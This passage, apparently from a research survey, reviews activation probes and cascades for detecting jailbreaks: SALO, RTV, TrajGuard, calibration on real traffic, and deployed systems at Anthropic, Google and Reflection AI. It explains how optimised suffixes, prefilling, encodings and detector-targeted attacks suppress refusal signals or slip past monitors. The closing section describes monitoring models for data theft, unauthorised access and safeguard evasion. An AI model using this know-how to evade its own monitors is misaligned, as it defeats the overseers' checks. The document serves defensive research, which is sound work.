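| Plain harmful minus plain harmless | 9.0 | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| Detected jailbreaks minus missed jailbreaks | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Missed jailbreaks minus plain harmless | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

A random direction in Llama would have an energy of about 64/4,096, or 1.6%, so the probe is only slightly better than chance at capturing the direction that separates missed jailbreaks from harmless prompts. This is partly because Doda defined the missed jailbreaks by their low probe scores, so they were bound to resemble harmless prompts in the part of the activation that the probe uses.

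The width experiment doesn't have this problem. A likely reason for its result is that the wider probe was trained on the same plain prompts, so it had no examples showing how wrapped requests differ from harmless prompts.

### High scores earlier in the prompt

Doda then applied the same probes at every token of the missed jailbreaks. A text search found the original request inside 87 of the 250 prompts missed in Llama, 65 of 118 in Mistral and 127 of 328 in OLMo3. In all of these prompts, the probe's score was above the threshold somewhere in the request and below it at the final token. In Llama, the score averaged 0.998 at its highest point in the request and 0.174 at the final token.

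Scoring every token and using the maximum flagged 100% of the jailbreaks in all three models, but also 100% of XSTest's safe prompts. In Llama, the highest score in a safe prompt averaged 0.998, the same as in the harmful requests. Because the probe gives at least one token a high score in almost any prompt, the high scores inside the missed jailbreaks are weak evidence that the model represented harm there.

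The probes learned only from final tokens, and activations at other tokens have different averages and spreads. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a similar problem with other concepts. Directions fitted at the last token always did worse when scored by the maximum over all tokens.

Averaging the scores, by contrast, can dilute a strong signal from a few tokens. If ten tokens in a 500-token prompt score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.1. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, addresses this by taking the maximum over tokens or over the averages of short windows, using probes designed to read many positions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared three methods of combining tokens on deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations, and found that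 none was best for every task.

### A model of the whole sequence

Instead of looking for one high score, a detector can ask whether the sequence of activations looks more like a harmful prompt or a harmless one. Doda compressed each token's activation to 64 numbers with PCA and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to plain harmless ones. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as moving between a few unobserved states, in this case two, each with its own typical activations. It can then assign a probability to the entire sequence. For the T tokens of the user's message, with compressed activations z, the score is:

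```
score = (1/T) × [ log p_harmful(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_harmless(z₁, …, z_T) ]
```

Dividing by T keeps long prompts from getting extreme scores just because they have more tokens. Doda set the threshold on plain training prompts, without using any jailbreaks or XSTest prompts.

| Model | Wrapped requests detected | Final-token misses recovered | XSTest safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1% | 236 of 250 | 9.5% |
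| Mistral-7B | 97.0% | 106 of 118 | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 97.0% | 310 of 328 | 6.0% |

The sequence model did better than the final-token probe on both counts, but it still flagged 6–15% of the safe prompts. Doda presents it as a way to diagnose the probe's failures, not as a finished detector. The tests didn't include harmless requests in the same jailbreak templates, so the model may be reacting partly to the templates.

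### Tracing where a refusal begins

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (ICML 2026), Hu, Wang and colleagues looked for the tokens and layers that cause a refusal. They ran a model on pairs of prompts such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?". They then copied activations from the bomb prompt into the cake prompt, one token and three adjacent layers at a time, and checked whether the model refused to explain how to make a cake.

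Copying the activations for the harmful word caused refusals from the early layers on. Copying those at the next token had little effect in the early layers but a strong effect in the middle layers. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly returned at the final token. In Llama-3.2-3B, copying at the token right after the harmful word caused refusals more than 60% of the time at the best layers, compared with about 30% at the final token.

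Hu and colleagues conclude that the model forms its refusal soon after the harmful word. The experiment also fits a simpler explanation, that the copied activations carry only the information that the request is about a bomb, and later layers turn this into a refusal. In either case, a detector can use a signal that is present before the final token. A suffix can't change this signal, but rewording the request or putting text before it can.

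The tracing also helps explain why researchers disagree about the best layer. Copying worked at deeper layers for tokens further from the harmful word. A final-token probe such as SafeSwitch's may therefore need late layers, while a detector that reads the request's own tokens can use middle ones. Very early layers are a poor choice for detecting harm. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the middle-layer probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933, far better than the early-layer probe.

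### SALO

Hu and colleagues built a detector called SALO (Sparse Activation Localization Operator) to find this early pattern wherever it occurs. It takes the activations of every token in a window of middle layers, such as layers 5–15 in Llama-3.1-8B, and arranges them in a grid of layers by tokens. Small filters slide over the grid, each computing a weighted sum over three adjacent layers and two, three or five adjacent tokens. SALO keeps each filter's highest value anywhere in the prompt and combines these values into one score.

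Taking the maximum over tokens failed in Doda's test, but that probe was trained only on final tokens. SALO applies the maximum during training, so a filter that gives high values on harmless text raises the training loss. SALO's training set had about 5,500 ordinary safe and unsafe prompts, and the researchers removed any marked as jailbreaks.

The table gives detection rates in per cent, with each detector's threshold set to flag 10% of XSTest's safe prompts. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the first words of the model's answer.

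| Model | Detector | Plain requests | Prefilling | Optimised suffix | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | linear probe | 99.0 | 96.5 | 82.9 | 99.2 |
| | SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 88.3 | 98.8 |
| Mistral-7B | linear probe | 98.7 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 32.0 |
| | SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | linear probe | 93.4 | 87.3 | 64.2 | 98.8 |
| | SALO | 98.3 | 98.8 | 85.4 | 100.0 |

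SALO's advantage was largest in Mistral. In the other two models, the linear probe did as well as SALO on AutoDAN. A difference-in-means direction read at the last token did far worse, detecting 0.4% of the suffix attacks in Llama and none in Qwen. This fits the earlier finding that suffixes suppress the refusal direction there.

In Llama, a detector that averaged activations over all tokens before projecting onto the refusal direction flagged every attack but only 32% of the plain harmful requests, and it did no better than chance on XSTest. It was evidently responding to the form of the attacks rather than to harm.

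Taking the maximum contributed more to SALO's results than the shape of the filters. When Hu and colleagues replaced the maximum with an average, detection of AutoDAN in Llama fell from 100% to 0%. Filters that covered only one token and one layer still detected 80.0% of suffix attacks, compared with 85.4% for the full version, and did slightly better on plain requests and prefilling. The exact layers mattered little as long as the window covered the middle of the network. In Qwen, shrinking the window from layers 10–20 to layers 10–15 lowered the AUROC on XSTest from 0.946 to 0.860.

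SALO can detect only what the model recognises, so if a request is in a code that the model fails to decode, the pattern may never form. Hu and colleagues haven't tested models with 70 billion parameters or more, and they report detection only at a 10% false-positive rate. In a test on 70 prompts, suffixes optimised to evade SALO lowered its detection rate from 98.6% to 84.3%. Most of the prompts that evaded it no longer drew a harmful answer, but the search for suffixes ran for only 50 steps per prompt. Like Doda's tests, the evaluation included no harmless requests in the format of the attacks.

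### RTV

Zhang and colleagues' detector, JBShield, checks for two signals at the last token, each at its own layer. A "toxic" direction separates harmful from harmless prompts, and a "jailbreak" direction separates jailbreaks from plain harmful prompts. JBShield flags a prompt only if both signals are present, so an attacker who knows this rule has to suppress only one of them. Its accuracy averaged 95% across nine attacks and five models, but it needs 30 example prompts from each kind of attack.

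In response to this weakness, Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, designed Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which checks whether readings from several layers and token positions are consistent with each other. RTV computes the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction at three layers (18, 25 and 32 in Llama-3-8B) for each of the last five tokens. These 15 numbers form a "fingerprint" f.

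RTV compares the fingerprint with those of 100 plain harmless prompts and 100 plain harmful ones, using the Mahalanobis distance. For a group with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together, the distance is:

```
d(f) = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) )
```

Suppose the fingerprint had two numbers, one per layer, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A prompt that is 1 above the mean in both layers has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0, while a prompt that is 1 above the mean in one layer and 1 below in the other has a distance of about 4.5. Both prompts are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but the second combination is much rarer.

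A prompt's final score is the smaller of its distances to the harmless group and the harmful group. RTV flags the prompt if this score is higher than those of 95% of the plain prompts, so it needs no jailbreak examples. Plain harmful requests are close to the harmful group, so RTV lets them through and relies on the model to refuse them.

Derya and Sunar tested 50 prompts from each of nine attacks on Llama-3-8B. RTV detected every prompt from five of the attacks, including requests translated into Zulu or encoded in Base64, which rewrites text as strings of letters and digits. The table shows the percentage detected for the other four.

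| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts shared online | 91 | 96 |
| Optimised suffix | 98 | 88 |
| AutoDAN | 97 | 72 |
| PAIR | 77 | 58 |

JBShield had the advantage of examples from every attack. At a 5% false-positive rate, RTV detected all 164 prompts that the researchers had optimised to evade JBShield. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected 81% of them.

Comparing all three layers detected 100% of the same 164 prompts, only slightly more than the 97.6% detected with layer 18 alone. Layer 25 alone detected 68.9%. Reading several tokens also contributed, since the detection rate was 92.7% when all three layers were used with only the final token.

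RTV did worst on PAIR, whose fluent prompts have fingerprints close to those of harmless ones. Derya and Sunar list this as a limitation, along with having tested only one model and keeping the reference groups fixed while real traffic changes. An attacker with full knowledge of RTV still succeeded on 7% of prompts. The harmless prompts all came from Alpaca, and RTV flags whatever is unlike its reference prompts, so it might flag a harmless question in Zulu, which Derya and Sunar didn't test.

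### Detection while the model answers

Disguised requests, such as those PAIR produces, may become easier to detect once the model starts to answer them. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) monitors the model's activations as it writes the answer. At eight layers, it uses Mahalanobis distance to measure whether the tokens' activations are closer to those of harmful or harmless prompts, and averages the result over the last eight tokens. If this risk score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses generation and asks the same model to judge whether the exchange is harmful.

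In tests with 12 attacks on four models, an average of 52–75% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2–10% with TrajGuard. On Vicuna-7B, TrajGuard raised the false-positive rate on XSTest's safe prompts by 1.5 percentage points. Without the judge, false alarms on harmless prompts rose by 18.4 points.

For most attacks, TrajGuard stopped the answer after 18 to 33 tokens on average, though attacks using nested fictional scenes took about 86. The user will have seen the beginning of the answer by then unless the operator holds back the text. Liu and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to evade TrajGuard, and they expect specialised fields such as medicine or law may need new reference prompts.

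## False alarms on real traffic and the use of probes in deployed systems

In most test sets for jailbreak detectors, attacks make up about half of the prompts, or at least a large share. Attacks are rare in ordinary use, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than detected attacks.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. Its detector catches 41.6% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, the best average result at that rate in a comparison by Tehabsim and colleagues.

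```
jailbreaks caught    = 0.416 × 1,000   = 416
false alarms         = 0.01  × 999,000 = 9,990
share of flags right = 416 / (416 + 9,990) ≈ 4%
```

If the operator refused every flagged request, it would turn away 24 harmless requests for each jailbreak it stopped, and 584 jailbreaks would still get through. The model would have refused some of the 416 stopped jailbreaks anyway, since monitors tend to catch a smaller share of the attacks that a model answers.

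Raising the detection rate does little to increase the share of flags that are correct. Even if the detector caught all 1,000 jailbreaks at the same false-positive rate, only 9% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% while still catching 416 jailbreaks would raise that share to 29%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.04%, or one in 2,400 harmless requests.

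The figure of 1,000 attacks is invented, and a larger share of flags would be correct on a service that attracts more attackers. With 10,000 jailbreaks per million requests, about 30% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

### Four detectors and twelve kinds of attack

The 41.6% comes from *Beyond AUROC*, in which Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors on four open chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B). The detectors read different things inside the model:

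- The linear probe is logistic regression on the activations at one layer, trained on 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts.
- HiddenDetect scores activations at several layers by how they relate to the model's representation of refusal, which makes it the closest of the four to a refusal direction.
- GradSafe uses gradients, which describe how the model's weights would have to change to make a given answer more likely. It compares a prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
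- MTK (manifold trajectory kinetics) compares a prompt's activation at each layer with those of the same 1,600 prompts that trained the linear probe, which serve as its reference bank.

MTK sorts the reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt. Its measure at each layer is the average rank of the k nearest harmless references:

```
r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) × Σ mⱼ
```

Here mⱼ is the number of harmful references that are nearer than the j-th nearest harmless one. If k is 3 and the nearest references are, in order, harmless, harmless, harmful and harmless, the harmless ones have ranks 1, 2 and 4, so r is 7/3. An isolation forest, an algorithm for detecting unusual data points, takes the sequence of r across the layers and gives a high score to a prompt whose sequence is unlike those of harmless prompts.

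The twelve attack families include optimised suffixes, requests translated into Zulu, automated rewriting and persuasion. For comparison, the researchers ran a perplexity filter, which uses only the text and flags passages to which a language model assigns low probability.

### A threshold set on the wrong prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues first calibrated each detector by choosing the threshold at which it flagged 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a collection of tidy instructions written for training models. They then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from real users, taken from ToxicChat and WildChat. The table gives the linear probe's results in per cent. The last two columns are averages over the twelve attack families.

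| Model | ToxicChat prompts flagged | WildChat prompts flagged | Attacks detected, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8 | 23.2 | 95.4 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3 | 12.4 | 17.4 | 88.0 | 68.3 |
| Mistral | 16.6 | 25.6 | 76.5 | 50.6 |
| Vicuna | 16.4 | 15.2 | 76.5 | 40.3 |

The probe flagged 12–20% of ToxicChat prompts, two to four times its 5% limit, and MTK flagged 12–27%. Counting the perplexity filter as a detector, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of WildChat prompts.

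With a sample of only 200 prompts, chance alone could push the true rate to about 9%, but most of the combinations were above that. The main cause was that the detectors gave higher scores to real users' prompts than to Dolly's, so a threshold that 95% of Dolly falls below is too low for real traffic. For MTK and the linear probe, another reason is that some of their harmless reference prompts also came from Dolly. Sample size mattered less, since MTK flagged fewer real prompts when the researchers calibrated it on equally small samples of ToxicChat than it did with the Dolly threshold. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak markers made little difference.

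Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brings the false-positive rate back to about 5% but lowers the probe's detection rate (last column), which fell from 76.5% to 40.3% in Vicuna. Detection rates measured with a threshold from Alpaca or Dolly are therefore likely to be too optimistic for a public chatbot, as are low refusal rates on curated questions, such as those reported for AlignTree.

### High AUROC with almost no detection

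Calibrating on real prompts also showed that a detector with a good AUROC can miss almost all attacks from some families. The clearest case is SAA, which combines a jailbreak template with an optimised suffix. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA but detected only 0.2% of the attacks at the 5% budget.

On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA but detected only 11.4% of SAA prompts. The missed prompts scored just below the threshold, so lowering it enough to raise the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% would have caught them all.

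HiddenDetect ranked SAA attacks on Llama-3 incorrectly, nearly always scoring them below harmless prompts (AUROC 0.09). This is roughly what one would expect if the suffix suppresses refusal and the detector measures refusal, though Tehabsim and colleagues did not test this explanation. The linear probe did little better than guessing (AUROC 0.586).

The suffix was responsible for much of the failure. The released SAA prompts all share one underlying request, so the researchers built a new set with 850 different requests. MTK detected 0.7% of these on Llama-3 with the suffix and 96.9% without it. The perplexity filter caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even at a 1% false-positive rate, because the suffix is improbable text. It was poor at detecting fluent attacks, and its average detection rate over the twelve families never exceeded 18% at the same false-positive rate.

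SAA is an extreme case, but not the only one. Of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, 11 had at least one family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%. Excluding SAA, nine pairings still did, and in eight of those the Zulu requests were one such family.

### Detection at a 1% budget

The researchers then repeated the test with a budget of 1%. The table gives the average detection rate (%) over the twelve families at budgets of 5% and 1%.

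| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 57.0 → 12.5 | 74.2 → 17.4 | 60.8 → 16.0 | 55.4 → 36.9 |
| GradSafe | 69.7 → 22.0 | 64.6 → 20.0 | 35.0 → 17.8 | 41.0 → 21.3 |
| HiddenDetect | 48.8 → 7.9 | 8.5 → 1.2 | 9.4 → 0.8 | 52.9 → 26.8 |
| Linear probe | 70.5 → 36.3 | 68.3 → 41.6 | 50.6 → 28.6 | 40.3 → 18.8 |

At the stricter budget of 1% false alarms, the highest average detection rate is 41.6%, from the linear probe on Llama-3. MTK had the best average AUROC on that model, 0.962, but detected only 17.4% of attacks at this budget. The threshold must be higher than the scores of 99% of real users' harmless prompts, and for most of these detectors that is also higher than the scores of most attacks. Attack families that a detector misses entirely also lower the averages, as with the linear probe's 41.6%, which includes 0% on SAA.

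These figures don't allow a fair ranking of the methods, because the researchers adapted HiddenDetect for these models and used their own version of GradSafe outside Llama-2. The false-positive rates on new prompts also varied around the target. The linear probe on Llama-3 flagged two of 500 held-out ToxicChat prompts, or 0.4%. At that rate, the base-rate example would have about 4,000 false alarms, and 9% of flags would be correct, but an estimate based on two flagged prompts is uncertain.

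The researchers checked 40 answers that HarmBench's automatic grading had marked as harmful and found that only three contained harmful content someone could act on. They therefore treat the detection rates as measures of attack prompts detected, not of harmful answers prevented.

### Adding references for one attack can weaken others

An operator whose detector misses SAA might add SAA prompts to its reference data. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 harmful references with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. They then set the 5% threshold again. The figures are detection rates in per cent, averaged over three versions of the reference bank.

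| Model | SAA | Average of the other eleven families |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0 → 70.6 | 61.0 → 56.4 |
| Llama-3 | 0.2 → 100.0 | 78.5 → 72.7 |
| Mistral | 43.8 → 32.4 | 47.2 → 9.5 |
| Vicuna | 1.1 → 100.0 | 56.3 → 49.2 |

A control experiment used ordinary harmful prompts in place of the SAA-like references. Detection of SAA stayed below 1% on Llama-3 and Vicuna, so the gains there came from the SAA-like references, not the disturbance. The control lowered the other families' average on Llama-2 to 55.5%, so the small loss on that model may be unrelated to SAA.

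On Mistral, the change made every result worse, likely because MTK detects unusual patterns rather than harmfulness itself. In the other three models, SAA prompts had fewer harmful references near them than harmless prompts did. In Mistral they had more, so the same new references were added to a different initial pattern.

Even a random redraw of the reference bank can change detection greatly. When the researchers redrew it and kept the test prompts fixed, MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. MTK's released code uses one random seed per model. Among 50 seeds ranked by average AUROC, the released seed came first for three models and second for the fourth, so a single published result can overstate what a new draw would give. The study did not include a difference-in-means refusal direction, but the contrast sets used to compute one are also reference data, so a developer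 who changes them should measure every attack family again.

### What deployed probes are trained on

Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI (which develops the open model Beam) have each described probes built for use in live systems. All three train their probes on conversations or prompts labelled as harmful or harmless. None computes a refusal direction or picks a vector for its effect on refusals, so their results are evidence about reading activations in general but provide little evidence about the refusal direction itself.

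Their probes are also narrower than a general jailbreak detector. Anthropic's covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other two cover cyberattacks. This should make a low false-alarm rate easier to reach, since most traffic has nothing to do with weapons, although legitimate security work can closely resemble an attack.

The usual answer to the base-rate problem is a cascade, in which a probe that needs little compute checks every request and a model that needs more compute checks the ones the probe flags. In the example with one million requests, suppose the probe has a 5% false-positive rate and catches 683 of the 1,000 jailbreaks, as the linear probe on Llama-3 would. It would also flag 49,950 harmless requests. If the second model then clears 99% of those and confirms 90% of the flagged jailbreaks, about 500 false alarms and 615 detected jailbreaks remain,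 so 55% of the final flags are correct.

This calculation assumes that the second model does as well on requests the probe flagged as on others, which may be too optimistic. A cascade can remove false alarms, but it can't catch the 317 jailbreaks that the probe missed, because they never reach the second model.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system has this structure. A linear probe follows every exchange as the model writes, and when its score passes a threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange as well. The final score combines the two:

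```
final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score
```

Both parts evaluate the answer together with the request. Anthropic's earlier system checked the two separately, and Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past it by scattering a request through benign material or having the model answer in coded language. The request or the answer could then look harmless when checked alone.

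The probe has to give a score at every token, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Consider two exchanges with the same harmless opening, one of which later turns harmful. An ordinary cross-entropy loss would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the opening, because half of its examples carry each label. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this with a weighted loss. They first average the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens, giving a smoothed score z̄ₜ at each position t, and then weight the positions:

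```
wₜ   = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ)            (sum over all positions s)
loss = Σ wₜ × cross-entropy(label, z̄ₜ)
```

Suppose an exchange had three positions, with smoothed scores of −3, 0 and 3. Their weights in the training loss would be 0.002, 0.047 and 0.950. If the exchange is labelled "harmful", the low score at the first position adds almost nothing to the loss, so the probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless. If the exchange is labelled "harmless", nearly all the weight falls on the third position, which has the high score, so confident false alarms are heavily penalized. This suits a system where a single flag can cut off the answer. The smoothing keeps one odd token from triggering a flag.

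The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to find jailbreaks, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Removing the smoothing, removing the weighting, or reading fewer layers each let more attacks through. With activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with the Haiku 4.5 classifier. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifier, which is a reason not to let it refuse requests by itself.

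The two also complement each other. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers, and averaging their scores stopped more attacks than using either alone. The researchers chose the best weights on the test data itself, which slightly overstates the benefit of combining them, but equal weights worked almost as well.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much computation a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need. They assumed 46 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, with one multiplication and one addition for each entry. That comes to 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a text classifier would take about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

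From December 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic ran the full system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a "shadow deployment", a trial in which a system's decisions are recorded but not acted on. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Even if every flag was a mistake, the false-positive rate would be about a twentieth of the 1% budget in *Beyond AUROC*.

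The table compares the system with its predecessors. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Added computation (earlier system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
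| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves computation, but it may not be more secure than the two systems before it, because the last three rates are based on two, five and one vulnerabilities respectively. In about 1,700 hours of attempts on the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at that level of detail.

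### Google's probes for Gemini

Averaging over tokens dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* measures how severe this effect can be. Google's researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on prompts close to the model's limit of about a million tokens, with attack requests hidden among whole code repositories.

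The table gives error rates in per cent. The "moving average" probe takes the highest running average of token scores in the prompt. Google's chosen probe applies an attention probe's learned token weights within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window score. The last row is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the text.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless multi-turn security talk flagged |
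|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Google's chosen probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 19.7 |

The plain linear probe missed one in seven attacks in short prompts and almost every attack in long ones. Using the highest moving average of the probe's scores fixed this but caused false alarms on long harmless prompts, which have many chances to produce a high score. The windowed probe kept both missed attacks and false alarms low, but it still missed a quarter of the attacks that build up over several turns.

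Google set its thresholds to minimise a weighted sum of errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack. Google chose these weights partly because real attacks are rare, and other operators could reasonably choose differently.

The cascade uses two thresholds on the probe score. It passes prompts below the lower threshold, flags those above the higher one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A setting that cost a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt also had a lower error than Flash. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is more certain than the reduction in error. Google used these findings when it deployed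 probes against cyber misuse in its live Gemini services.

Attackers with knowledge of a detector can evade it by optimising against it, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that its methods do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

### A probe for cyber misuse by agents

By late 2026, much of the concern was about agents, which use tools to work through long tasks and can do damage at any step. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for agents running on Beam. The probe is a small recurrent network that reads one layer and has about 350,000 adjustable weights. Unlike a linear probe, it keeps a running summary of the conversation and updates it at every token, so its score can depend on what came before.

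Alfano and colleagues divided conversations into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and had a language model label more than a million of them. Labeling each chunk, rather than the whole conversation, lets the probe learn that a request was harmful and the refusal that followed was not. In a matched comparison of the two methods, they measured AUROC only up to a 10% false-positive rate, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on chunk labels scored about 0.90 at identifying harmful requests, while those trained on conversation labels scored about 0.64. Conversation labels were slightly better for detecting whether a conversation contained any harm (0.96 against 0.95).

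With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text. With a 1% limit, the probe detected 65.0% and Kimi K3 27.7%. The comparison somewhat favours the probe because it was trained on labels from the same procedure that produced the test labels, whereas Kimi K3 followed a written policy and read each chunk once. On isolated requests from a public benchmark, the text classifiers outperformed the probe at low false-positive rates.

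The thresholds did not carry over evenly to different kinds of data, much as in *Beyond AUROC*. These are the results at the 5% setting, in per cent of conversations:

| Source of conversations | Harmful ones detected | Harmless ones flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, from automated attacks | 97.8 | 2.5 |
| Deployment data | 92.5 | 6.9 |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 98.1 | 9.6 |
| Gray Swan, a security testing company | 89.8 | 19.3 |

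The Gray Swan figure for harmless conversations is imprecise, with a standard error of nearly 9 points. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another dataset, the probe flagged 0.56%. At that rate, it would interrupt 5,600 sessions in a million. The stricter setting flagged 0.09%, so it would interrupt about 900, but it would miss more attacks.

Gray Swan had also run an automated attacker against Beam before the probe existed. Alfano and colleagues replayed its recorded successes and estimate that, with the probe, the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged by the end of the answer would have fallen from 8.27% to 0.56%. The number of harmful goals that at least one unflagged attack could reach would have fallen from 77 to 16, out of 88.

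The probe caused a small but not negligible slowdown in practice. When it shared a processor with the model, output fell by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, because the system held back each token until the probe had scored it. Running the probe on its own processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%. The estimate for Gemma leaves out these delays because it counts only arithmetic operations.

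### Monitoring the model's own conduct

Companies have also begun to use activations to monitor for misbehaviour by the model itself, without a jailbreak attempt by a user. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for the company's internal traffic that starts with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. According to SecurityWeek, the probes check every token the model produces, and the later stages look for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to get around safeguards. As in the cascades against misuse, the probes flag traffic for closer review.

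One reason for the interest in probes is that a model's written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and that this makes it more urgent to develop monitors that read activations directly. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks fully towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. As of December 2026, the team does not consider tools that read a model's internal activity reliable enough to be a primary defence.
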